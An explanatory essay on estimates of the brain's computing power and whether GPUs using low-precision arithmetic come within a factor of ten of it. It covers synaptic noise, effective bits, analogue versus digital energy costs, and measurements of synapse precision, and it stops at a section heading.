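# Can GPUs match the brain's noisy, low-precision computation to within an order of magnitude?

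## The claim and the terms it uses

Researchers usually estimate the human brain's computing power in operations per second. They count events in the brain, decide how many operations each event is worth, multiply the two, and compare the result with the speed of a computer. That computer is now most often a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that companies first built to draw video games. GPUs now run most artificial intelligence because they do thousands of simple calculations at once.

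*Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts' survey of published estimates, gives a range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second for the brain. A single GPU is comparable to the estimates towards the low end, and some writers hold that one chip already comes within a factor of ten of the brain. They argue that the brain's parts are noisy, so each of its operations may need only a few bits of precision, and that a GPU performs far more operations per second when each one uses few bits.

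### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the standard picture of how neurons work. A neuron has a cell body, a set of branching dendrites that mostly receive signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The cell keeps different concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions on the two sides of its membrane, which produces a voltage. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump is called a spike, or action potential. To a first approximation, spikes are all-or-nothing and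 don't vary in size.

The spike runs down the axon to its branches, which end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it lets calcium into the tip of the axon, which can cause small sacs to release chemicals called neurotransmitters into a narrow gap. The chemicals drift across and bind to receptors on the receiving cell, opening ion channels and shifting that cell's voltage. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a *synaptic event*, and most counts of the brain's operations start from it. An average neuron has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so a single spike can set off thousands of synaptic events.

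The strength of a synapse, or its *synaptic weight*, is the expected amount by which a spike through it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. Weights change with experience, and these changes make up much of the brain's learning. The effect of the same spike at the same synapse varies because each sac releases its contents only with some probability. Carlsmith quotes textbook figures for the average probability at a release site that range from below 0.1 in some axon endings to above 0.9 in others. Such variation in the response to the same input is called *noise*, and it limits how many different values a neuron or an observer could tell apart.

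### Operations and bits

Computers store many numbers in floating-point form, a kind of scientific notation in which significant digits are multiplied by a base raised to an exponent. A *FLOP* is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers, and *FLOP/s* is the number of FLOPs per second. The basic step of an artificial neural network is the *multiply-accumulate*, which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. Engineers usually count this as two FLOPs. A synaptic event is similar, but a spike is all or nothing, so the weight is only ever multiplied by one or zero, and only the addition is needed. Carlsmith's simplest model therefore counts a synaptic event as one FLOP, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage.

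A figure in FLOP/s doesn't specify how exact the numbers in the calculation are. *Precision*, or *bit width*, is the number of bits that represent each number, and *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ values: 16 values with 4 bits, 256 with 8, about 65,000 with 16 and about 4.3 billion with 32. A standard FLOP uses 32 bits, but GPUs also support 16-bit, 8-bit and even 4-bit *number formats*, which are hardware schemes for storing numbers. In a comment under the AI Impacts survey, one reader asked whether its figures referred to single or double precision (32 or 64 bits) and called FLOPS meaningless without an answer, which is a fair complaint about figures for both chips and brains.

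A brain has no number format, so the equivalent measure for a biological signal is its *effective bits*, the number of bits needed to represent as many values as can be reliably told apart despite the noise. If noise limits an observer to distinguishing 16 levels of a synapse's strength, the synapse has four effective bits, however finely its chemistry varies. *Variable precision* means that exactness differs between elements or changes over time, as when a synapse grows or more neurons pool their signals.

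An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. A chip's *peak throughput* is the most operations per second it could do, and its *achieved throughput* is the number it does on a real workload. The two can differ by an order of magnitude, because the arithmetic units often sit idle while they wait for data. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), peak FLOP/s have grown roughly threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored data, has grown 1.6-fold. Peak throughput has therefore become a steadily worse guide to performance on workloads that fetch a lot of data.

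### How the argument arose

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the classic estimates of the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, observed that robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image. The retina seems to make a million such detections ten times a second, which would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes his earlier estimate of 10¹³, which differed by a factor of ten because he had scaled up from the same retina by number of neurons instead of size.

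The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he estimated that the brain has a hundred trillion connections, each performing 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Both men used such figures to forecast when computers would equal the brain, and both knew that hardware was only part of what was needed. Kurzweil called it necessary but not sufficient, because software is also required.

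Carlsmith's report served a different kind of forecast, Open Philanthropy's estimate of when advanced AI might arrive. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was investigating how much computation it would take to train such a system, that is, to produce the finished software by running it repeatedly on data. She drew on estimates of the brain's FLOP/s. A biological quantity used this way is called a *biological anchor*. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his figure as the human benchmark.

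By then GPUs had reached this range, at least at low precision. *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ "low-medium precision" multiply-adds per second and that a 2021 GPU performs up to 10¹⁵ low-bit operations per second. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about what a single gaming card can do, as a very conservative upper bound for running an artificial general intelligence, here meaning a system with the abilities of a first-rate human scientist.

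The argument behind such comparisons has five premises:

1. The brain handles a certain number of synaptic events per second. Synapse counts, recordings of firing rates and the brain's energy budget bear on this, since every spike costs energy.
2. Each synaptic event is worth one or a few low-precision operations. The evidence comes from measurements of synapses and their noise, and from models of what a neuron does with its inputs.
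3. A GPU performs about that many low-precision operations per second. Manufacturers' specifications give the peak, tests on real workloads give the achieved rate, and experiments with artificial networks show how few bits are usable.
4. The brain and the GPU are therefore within a factor of ten of each other. This is arithmetic on the three numbers above, and attempts to run brain-sized networks on real machines provide a check.
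5. Any remaining error is too small to matter for forecasts. What counts here is how quickly computing power grows, and how far a forecast moves when someone changes the brain estimate in it.

"Within a factor of ten" is hard to establish because errors in the estimates multiply. Carlsmith's range for synaptic events per second spans a factor of one hundred, even before accounting for uncertainty about how much computation each event represents. Two best guesses can be within a factor of ten of each other while the true values are much further apart.

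Noise could also reduce the number of operations needed to model each event. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists noise and redundancy among neurons as reasons to suspect that modeling every synapse would be overkill. If so, one operation per event is too many. But a synapse that carries only four effective bits may still process them in complicated ways over time, and modeling it would then take more operations per event. Low precision makes each operation less demanding but doesn't determine how many are needed.

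### Four meanings of "match"

A GPU can match a brain in one sense and fail in another, and writers often slide between the senses.

The weakest is **equal raw arithmetic**, meaning that the chip performs as many operations per second as someone has assigned to the brain. The five premises, if true, establish this much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures a civilisation's computing in "brain-equivalents" of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, treats the unit as a convenience and says it is not claiming that this much digital computing would reproduce a human mind.

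**Performing the same tasks** is a stricter standard. The machine must turn the same inputs into outputs as good as a person's, by any method. Carlsmith's examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, or refereeing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. The operation count covers only the hardware, and a chip that can perform enough operations would still need a suitable program to do these tasks.

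**Simulating the brain's mechanisms** means reproducing what the cells, or even the molecules, do. The computing power this takes depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Carlsmith reports estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of neuron populations to 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* illustrates how this differs from doing the task with a laptop that multiplies two numbers by simulating a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, which is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying them directly. Emulating a game console also takes far more computing power when the emulation is exact. In 2011 a programmer struggled to get a perfectly faithful emulator of the Super Nintendo, a 3-megahertz machine from 1990, to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, although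 rough emulators had run its games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Having enough computing power also doesn't guarantee a working simulation. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says modern GPUs can supply the computation needed to simulate the worm's nervous system. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, because people did not know enough about what the neurons do.

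The last sense is **running at the same speed on one machine**, which requires a chip to hold the whole network in memory and fetch the right parts of it in time. *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* estimates that a single 2021 GPU has less than a thousandth of the memory that a brain-sized network needs, although its arithmetic is otherwise favourable to GPUs. It proposes using about 1,000 GPUs, which could together run about 1,000 copies of the network at once. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of his simulated brain, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate, and he warns that his FLOP/s figures cannot by themselves show which actual computers would be sufficient.

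### Enough, least and equivalent

Even for the task-performing sense, which is the one Carlsmith cares about, a count of the brain's operations supports a weaker conclusion than people tend to draw from it. He explains why with an analogy. Someone wants to build a bridge across the local river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. Their only example is the old bridge. If it is made of brick, they can count the bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough. The minimum could still be much lower, because they can't learn how efficient bridges can be by studying only one.

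An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is an amount of computation that would be enough for a model to do everything the brain does, given the right software. A better design might need far less. If such a model uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a chip that performs 10¹⁴ may therefore still be powerful enough. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and take up most of its resources. If so, the estimate would be close to the true minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate Christiano's claim.

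The brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so every FLOP/s figure for it is a translation. Asking for such a figure is like asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to, a question Carlsmith regards as ill-posed until the person asking says more about what they want to know. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* describes two ways to translate: count one FLOP for each time a neuron or connection could fire, or work out the FLOP/s needed to run an accurate model of the cells. The two results may not agree. A count used for comparison with GPUs also needs a bit width, because an 8-bit operation is smaller than a 32-bit one.

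One could try to make "equivalent" more precise by adding conditions. The machine might have to work in a brain-like way, but Carlsmith finds it hard to see a non-arbitrary cut-off for how brain-like it must be. Or the system might have to be one that engineers could find and train, which adds further unknowns about training. He settles for asking which amounts of compute are enough for the brain's tasks, and he concedes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is strictly required.

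## How noise limits the number of bits, and what each extra bit costs

A signal's effective bits are the base-2 logarithm of the number of levels a receiver can tell apart. That number depends on how widely the signal varies compared with the noise. Suppose a voltage signal has a standard deviation of 16 millivolts, and noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 millivolt. About 95% of the signal's values fall within a 64-millivolt range, and levels must be about 4 millivolts apart for the receiver to rarely confuse them. The range therefore fits about 16 levels, or four bits.

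Information theory has a formula for this. If the signal and the noise both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

b = ½ log₂(1 + S)

where b is the number of effective bits and S is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. In the example S is 16² = 256, and the formula gives 4.0 bits. A ratio of 3 gives one bit, 15 gives two, and 65,535 gives eight. Each extra bit requires a ratio about four times as high, because the standard deviation of the noise has to halve and the variance is its square. The formula is an upper limit, which a sender can approach only by spreading a message over many uses of the channel. Someone who has to read each value straight away will usually get somewhat less.

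### Noise and what resembles it

A ruler marked only in centimetres gives the same rounded answer every time, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce the error from coarse resolution. Noise changes the answer each time, so averaging many measurements does reduce the error. *Analog synthetic biology* (Sarpeshkar, 2014), an analysis of computing in living cells, lists rounding as a source of error in digital computation and thermal fluctuations as the source in analogue computation, which represents a quantity by a continuous voltage, current or concentration. An 8-bit number on a GPU and a synapse with eight effective bits can therefore distinguish the same number of values but make different kinds of error.

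Noise can help a system search a space of possibilities too large to check one by one, as Sarpeshkar notes, and it can help detect weak signals. If the brain uses noise in these ways, a GPU that imitates it has to generate random numbers, which adds operations.

Some of the variability that experimenters measure may also come from signals they didn't record. Suppose an animal sees the same picture twice, and one of its neurons fires five spikes the first time and nine the second. The difference could be random, or it could come from a signal sent by another part of the brain. The two cases look the same in the data if nobody recorded that signal. But other neurons may receive the signal too, in which case the difference can carry information they use. Treating all the variability as noise can therefore make the estimate of effective bits too low.

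### The bits in one synaptic response

Synapses release neurotransmitter by chance, and this alone limits how much a single response can reveal about a synapse's strength. Take a synapse with n release sites, each of which releases one sac with probability p when a spike arrives, independently of the others. One site contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1−p). Means and variances of independent sites add up. The whole synapse therefore releases np sacs on average, with a variance of np(1−p). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative variation:

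√(np(1−p)) / np = √((1−p)/(np))

To convert this to bits, we have to choose what counts as the signal. A common choice is to use the square of the mean response as the signal's power, which gives S = np/(1−p). Synapses in the cortex often have between one and ten release sites. The table applies the Gaussian formula to such synapses at several release probabilities, and includes a much larger synapse for comparison.

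| Release sites (n) | Release probability (p) | Relative variation | Effective bits per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 300% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 89% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 32% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 11% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10% | 3.3 |

These values are rough, especially in the top rows, because the output of one or a few sites is far from a bell curve. A single site has only two possible outcomes, so it can carry at most one bit, but the formula gives 1.7 at p = 0.9. The table also leaves out other sources of noise, such as differences in how much each sac contains, which would lower the figures.

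At p = 0.5 the signal-to-noise ratio equals n, so a single response would need 255 release sites to carry four bits and 65,535 to carry eight. Ordinary cortical synapses have far fewer. A synapse's size or number of receptors could still store its strength much more precisely than one spike reveals, and measurements of synapse size concern this stored strength. The receiving neuron has to combine several responses to use that extra precision.

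### Why a bit costs four times as much

The average of N independent samples, each with a noise variance of σ², has a variance of σ²/N, so the error falls with the square root of N. Each extra bit requires halving the error, which takes four times as many samples. The synapse with five sites and p = 0.5 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 for one spike, so it needs 51 spikes to convey its strength to four bits, about 205 for five bits and about 13,000 for eight. Sending the same signal through many similar synapses at once would take the same number of synaptic events but less time.

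This only works if the errors are independent. If the errors of any two samples have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of N samples is σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/N), which never falls below ρσ². Even a correlation of 0.01 limits averaging to a tenfold reduction in error, which adds 3.3 bits.

In analogue computers, the energy needed for precision grows at the same rate. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) proposes repeating an operation and averaging the results, with more repeats for network layers that need more precision. Each extra bit takes four times as many repeats, and so four times the energy per multiply-accumulate. A designer can instead use a larger capacitor, the component that stores charge. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, explains that the noise voltage on a capacitor is inversely proportional to the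 square root of its capacitance. Where this thermal noise dominates, one more bit therefore requires four times the capacitance and four times the energy.

Some circuits need more than four times the power for each extra bit. Khanna (2019), in lecture slides on analogue-to-digital converters, gives the example of the flash converter, which compares its input with every level at once. An extra bit doubles the number of comparators and requires each one to be twice as exact, so the power rises eightfold. Khanna also notes that noise determines only part of the power a converter uses, and the factor of four applies only to that part.

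The gap between analogue and digital circuits grows quickly with the number of bits. *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (2026) compares 8-bit with 16-bit addition. In an analogue system limited by thermal noise, 16-bit addition takes (2⁸)², or 65,536, times the resources of 8-bit addition, compared with twice the resources in a digital system.

### Charge carriers and logic gates

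Jacob Cannell used the same relationship to estimate what a synapse needs. His essay *Brain Efficiency*, the source of the GPU comparison and the memory estimate in the previous section, treats an analogue operation as the combined effect of N carriers, such as ions or electrons. Each carrier makes a yes-or-no transition, which fails with probability α. The operation's precision in bits is log₂ N, the most that a count of N carriers could convey, minus the bits lost to random errors, measured by the entropy of the binomial noise.

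For large N, the entropy of a binomial distribution is close to ½ log₂(2πe·N·α(1−α)), where e is about 2.718. Subtracting this from log₂ N leaves

b ≈ ½ log₂( N / (2πe·α(1−α)) )

Cannell takes α to be at least 0.06 for a single electron at about 70 millivolts, the kind of voltage the brain works with. He remarks that this value happens to simplify the mathematics, and it does: 2πe × 0.06 × 0.94 is 0.96, so the denominator almost disappears. What is left is b ≈ ½ log₂ N, or

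N ≈ 4ᵇ

Eight bits therefore need about 65,000 carriers, while five need 1,024 and four need only 256. The formula gives 8.3 bits for 100,000 carriers, so Cannell's "about 100k" for an 8-bit operation is right to the nearest order of magnitude.

The energy used by a digital multiplier grows much more slowly with bit width. Long multiplication of two b-bit numbers multiplies each bit of one by each bit of the other, then sums the b² products with roughly b² adders. Doubling the bit width therefore makes the circuit about four times as large. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) puts a 32-bit multiply-accumulate at roughly 1,000 logic gates and calculates that the theoretical minimum energy falls by a factor of 16 when the width drops to 8 bits. Going from 8 bits to 16 multiplies the energy by about four in a digital multiplier and by 65,536 in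 an analogue one.

These rules describe how resource use grows with precision, but they don't show which method is more efficient at a given precision, because a gate and an ion require different amounts of resources. In *Analog Versus Digital*, which compares electronics with the brain, Sarpeshkar (1998) argued that the most efficient computer mixes analog and digital computation, spreading information over many wires and giving each an optimal signal-to-noise ratio. He thought the brain probably works this way, and that this helps explain how it can run on only 12 watts.

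His later paper on cells sets out the reasoning. An analogue circuit puts many bits on one wire and uses physics to do arithmetic. For example, two currents that flow into the same wire add up without any logic gates. This saves many parts at low precision, but at high precision the wire has to be almost free of noise, and the resources needed to achieve that grow exponentially with the number of bits. A digital circuit gives each bit its own wire, so no wire has to be very precise. It needs many more parts from the start, but the number grows slowly with the number of bits, so beyond some precision it always needs fewer resources than an analogue circuit.

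The precision at which digital computation becomes more efficient than analogue depends on the task and the technology. Sarpeshkar calculated it for a yeast cell that adds two numbers. In the analogue version, each number controls a gene for the same protein, and the total amount of that protein is the sum. Two genes are enough at any precision, but more precision takes more molecules. In the digital version, proteins act as logic signals, with about 20,000 molecules representing a 1 and 100 representing a 0, and an 8-bit adder needs 129 such signals. Digital addition starts to use fewer molecules at about 8 bits and less energy at about 10 bits, where the sum would take almost the cell's whole energy supply. If 2,000 molecules could represent a 1, digital addition would start to use less energy at about 7 bits. Sarpeshkar thinks real cells probably combine many analogue computations of 2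 to 5 bits each.

Combining low-precision parts avoids most of the exponential growth in carriers if each part represents different digits of the number. *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* illustrates this with three ways to count pulses to 12 bits: twelve one-bit digital units, one 12-bit analogue unit, or three 4-bit analogue units that pass on a carry like the wheels of an odometer. By the 4ᵇ rule, the single 12-bit unit needs nearly 17 million carriers, while the three 4-bit units need 768 in total, plus whatever the carry requires. Averaging low-precision samples doesn't avoid this growth, because every sample repeats the same leading digits.

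For the multiply-accumulates in neural networks, Murmann finds that analogue circuits can beat digital ones, typically below 8 bits. With one-bit weights, analogue chips used about 4 femtojoules (4 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) or less per multiply-accumulate, but digital chips of similar layout came close to that. Arithmetic is also a small part of a digital chip's energy use. Murmann cites 75 femtojoules for a 16-bit multiply-accumulate and about 1,000 for fetching one byte from a small on-chip memory.

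### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

The carrier rule was at the centre of a long argument on LessWrong about how close the brain comes to the physical limits of computing. The usual reference point is the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must give off to erase one bit. Erasure turns two possible states into one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states can't shrink, so the surroundings must gain states, which they do by warming slightly. The minimum heat is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.

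Cannell argued that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the practical limit for a computer of its size. He assumed that its more precise synapses work at around 8 bits and gave each of the 100,000 carriers about 0.1 eV. At his count of synaptic operations per second, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. He estimated that signalling along the brain's wiring takes up to another watt, out of the roughly 10 watts the brain uses in total. The limit mattered to him because, if the brain is near it, hardware that matches the brain will have little room left for improvement, and AI is less likely to far surpass humans soon after it reaches their level.

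The estimate is very sensitive to the number of bits. At 5 bits, roughly the average Cannell cites from measurements of synapses, each operation needs 64 times fewer carriers than at 8 bits. He acknowledged that most synapses are well below 8 bits but pointed out that the precise ones account for most of the total. Even if only one synapse in ten had 8 bits and the rest had 4, the average would be about 6,800 carriers, and the precise tenth would account for 97% of them. But nobody in the argument showed that a tenth of synapses are that precise.

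Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, thought that Cannell's conclusion failed a basic sanity check. When a synapse passes on a spike, it releases some 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, and thousands of ions flood through the membrane. The cell then has to pump all of these back. Each of these steps is irreversible and gives off heat. Yudkowsky couldn't see how a system that moves so many particles to transmit one spike could be close to maximally efficient.

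Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than transmit one bit. It stores a weight, updates it and multiplies the incoming signal by it, and an analogue device needs many carriers to do this with a tolerable signal-to-noise ratio. The 4ᵇ rule partly supports him, because ten thousand independent carriers give about 6.6 bits of precision. They aren't redundant if the synapse needs that much precision and has to achieve it by analogue means.

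But the molecules are not independent. A sac releases thousands of them together or none, so the number of sacs limits the precision of a response long before the number of molecules does. With five release sites and p = 0.5, one response carries about 1.3 bits, even if 100,000 ions cross the membrane. Cannell took the match between his predicted number of carriers and the number of ions that cross at a typical synapse as support for his model. The match shows only that the ion current could carry 8 bits, and the release-site calculation suggests that a single response of the synapse usually can't. The extra particles may serve another purpose, such as amplifying the signal enough to change the receiving cell's voltage, which Cannell also mentions.

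In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil disputed Cannell's physics. Cannell had assumed that a reliable bit takes about 50 times the Landauer minimum energy, because a switch needs a high energy barrier to keep thermal noise from flipping it. DaemonicSigil replied that a computer can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and that only kT ln 2 has to become heat. DaemonicSigil also objected that nothing in physics requires an 8-bit multiplication to be analogue. A digital one has to erase at most 16 input bits, which requires a minimum of less than 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's analogue version. Even if the brain needs the randomness of analogue signals, that doesn't justify the higher figure, because taking in random bits from the environment yields energy instead of using it.

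Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, including brains and GPUs, which waste all the energy of each bit. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. *Thermal noise driven computing* supports him on conventional switches. It estimates that low-error operation takes about 70 kT per bit, roughly 100 times the Landauer minimum, at a time when microprocessors used more than 25,000 kT. But DaemonicSigil was right about the stronger claim. The limit holds only for machines that throw away their signal energy, so it is an engineering limit, and thermodynamics doesn't rule out better machines.

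A prize contest drew more than 100 comments on the essay, many of them about wires. Cannell had modelled a wire as a chain of nanometre-sized tiles, each using energy to copy a bit from the previous one. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, one entrant calculated that an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre as heat, about 1/200 of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell had claimed was the minimum. The organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, concluded that the tile model was probably invalid. This undermines the wiring half of the energy estimate but does not affect the carrier rule.

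Another critic in the comments questioned whether the energy calculation was about the brain's computation. A gas in a container isn't performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s just because simulating its particles might take that much. Likewise, a synapse that an engineer can model as an 8-bit multiplier isn't necessarily doing 8-bit multiplication for the brain. A processor's FLOP/s figure is the rate at which it can multiply any numbers a user gives it, and no one can use synapses this way. The critic also suspected that many neurons could be removed without changing what the brain computes, much as engineers remove parts of artificial networks with little effect.

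Cannell replied that people count a GPU's operations whether or not the program makes good use of them, and that the brain's should be counted the same way. That is a fair defence of counting operations to measure hardware, but it doesn't establish how many bits a synapse needs. A GPU's bit width is set by its design, while a synapse's depends on the model fitted to it. A model that reproduces every fluctuation needs more bits than one that reproduces only the differences the rest of the brain responds to.

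Cannell's energy estimate limits how precise synapses could be, but it can't show how precise they are, because he assumed 8 bits. Real synapses use energy for every ion they move, as Yudkowsky insisted, so the exponential rule applies to them even if better machines might avoid it. On Cannell's figures, 8-bit synapses use 0.1 to 1 watt, and using the brain's entire 10 watts on them would raise their precision to between 10 and 11 bits. Sixteen-bit analogue synapses would need 65,536 times the power of 8-bit ones, or roughly 7 to 70 kilowatts. A 32-bit FLOP is therefore far more precise than any single synaptic event in a human brain could be.

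## How many bits synapses and neurons carry

Cannell assumed that the brain's more precise synapses work at around 8 bits. The best-known measurement gives a minimum of 4.7 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming new memories.

### Matched synapses in the rat hippocampus

Most synapses that excite neurons in the cortex and hippocampus sit on dendritic spines, small bulbs joined to the dendrite by a thin neck. Synapses on spines with bigger heads have larger contact areas, more receptors and more sacs of neurotransmitter docked at the membrane, and recordings show that they are stronger. Neuroscientists therefore use the volume of the spine head as a proxy for synaptic weight.

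Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, imaged thin slices of rat hippocampus with an electron microscope and reconstructed in three dimensions a block of 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres containing 287 complete spines. Sometimes one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same spikes in the same receiving cell, so if activity determines a synapse's strength, they should have ended up equally strong. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely activity sets that strength.

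The team found ten such pairs in the block and seven more in tissue from two other rats. The median relative variation within a pair (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 8.3%, and it was no higher for small synapses than for large ones. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the relative variation was 39%, and the sizes matched no better than those of random pairs.

The spine heads varied 60-fold in volume. Bartol and colleagues counted the distinguishable sizes in that range by spacing them about 17% apart. This gives log 60 / log 1.17, or about 26 sizes, which is log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. They call 4.7 bits a minimum because errors in tracing the spines could make matched pairs look less alike than they are.

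The 17% spacing puts neighbouring sizes two standard deviations apart. If the errors follow a bell curve, a synapse will be closest to its intended size 69% of the time, a common threshold in experiments on perception. A threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits, and the same formula gives 14 or 15 sizes, just under 4 bits, at 95%, so a much stricter threshold lowers the estimate by less than one bit.

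Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* compared the finding of 26 synapse sizes with an older model that had three. That is about nine times as many sizes, but it only triples the capacity of a synapse, from 1.6 to 4.7 bits.

The spacing of the 26 synapse sizes also affects the choice of number format. The steps between sizes grow with the size of the synapse, much as the steps between floating-point numbers grow with the number. A format with equal steps would need about 350 levels to cover a 60-fold range in steps as small as the smallest one, which is more than 8 bits can represent.

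### From size to transmission

Bartol and colleagues point out that a single spike reveals very little of this precision. They calculated how many spikes are needed to average the randomness of neurotransmitter release down to 8.3%. At a release probability of 0.1, it takes 1,306 spikes, or about 22 minutes at one spike per second. At 0.5, it takes 145 spikes, or 2.4 minutes. Carlsmith quotes some release probabilities above 0.9, for which the same formula gives 16 spikes or fewer. Other sources of noise would lengthen these times.

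A synapse's size may also be an incomplete measure of its strength. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers*, a study of cat visual cortex, describes the link between contact area and strength as commonly assumed but not yet understood in that tissue. Contact areas there varied seven- or eightfold. The study cites recordings from connected neurons in rat cortex in which response size varied 20-fold, and simulations in which differences in release probability accounted for most of that variation.

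Bartol and colleagues mention earlier recordings from the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which found similar release probabilities at different contacts between the same two cells. These probabilities matched much less closely than spine sizes did, with about ten times the variability. If strength varied that much over the same 60-fold range, the formula would give only about four levels, or two bits. Some of the extra variability could come from the difficulty of measuring release, so two bits isn't a firm estimate either, but it shows how much the number of bits depends on treating spine size as strength.

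### Re-analyses and larger maps

The 2015 method is very sensitive to the largest spine in the sample. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues calculated in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024) that adding one big spine from an older data set would raise the number of sizes the method counts to 39. They proposed a method that such outliers barely affect. It sorts the spine heads by volume and groups them into bins, starting a new bin whenever a head differs from the smallest one in the current bin by more than the median difference within matched pairs.

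They applied it to the same block of rat tissue, using the ten pairs found there and 288 spine heads. The heads filled 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4. If every bin held the same number of synapses, a synapse would store log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits. Some bins held many more synapses than others, which lowered the figure to 4.1 bits.

The median relative variation in this analysis was 12%, up from 8.3%. A change of formula may explain most of the increase. Samavat and colleagues calculated the standard deviation by dividing by N − 1, which for two values gives a result √2 times as large as dividing by N. Multiplying 8.3% by √2 gives 11.7%.

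The 24 sizes are also not fully distinguishable. Each bin is as wide as the median difference within a pair, so half of the pairs differ by more than a whole bin, even though the two synapses in a pair are supposed to have the same strength. If these differences follow a bell curve, a median of 12% implies a standard deviation of about 18% for a single synapse. Comparing that error with the spread of sizes in the sample, on a logarithmic scale, gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 22. The Gaussian formula from the previous section then gives 2.3 bits. With only ten pairs, the uncertainty in the median alone allows a range of about 2 to 3 bits.

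Other parts of the hippocampus seem less precise. In *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2022) found five distinguishable synapse sizes, or 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus. They found ten sizes, or 3 bits, thirty minutes after stimulation that produces long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses.

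Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used published measurements from several mammals, including humans, to estimate 2 to 3 bits for spine volume and surface area. They compared how widely the sizes vary with an assumed smallest meaningful difference, rather than using matched pairs. Halving that assumed difference would add one bit to the estimate.

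They also found 4 to 5 bits in spine length, but length is a poor predictor of synaptic strength. Bartol and colleagues saw no correlation between neck length and head volume, and matched synapses often had necks of different lengths.

A paired measurement in human tissue should be possible, because *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) identified connections in which one neuron makes several synapses on another.

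### How much of the size is information?

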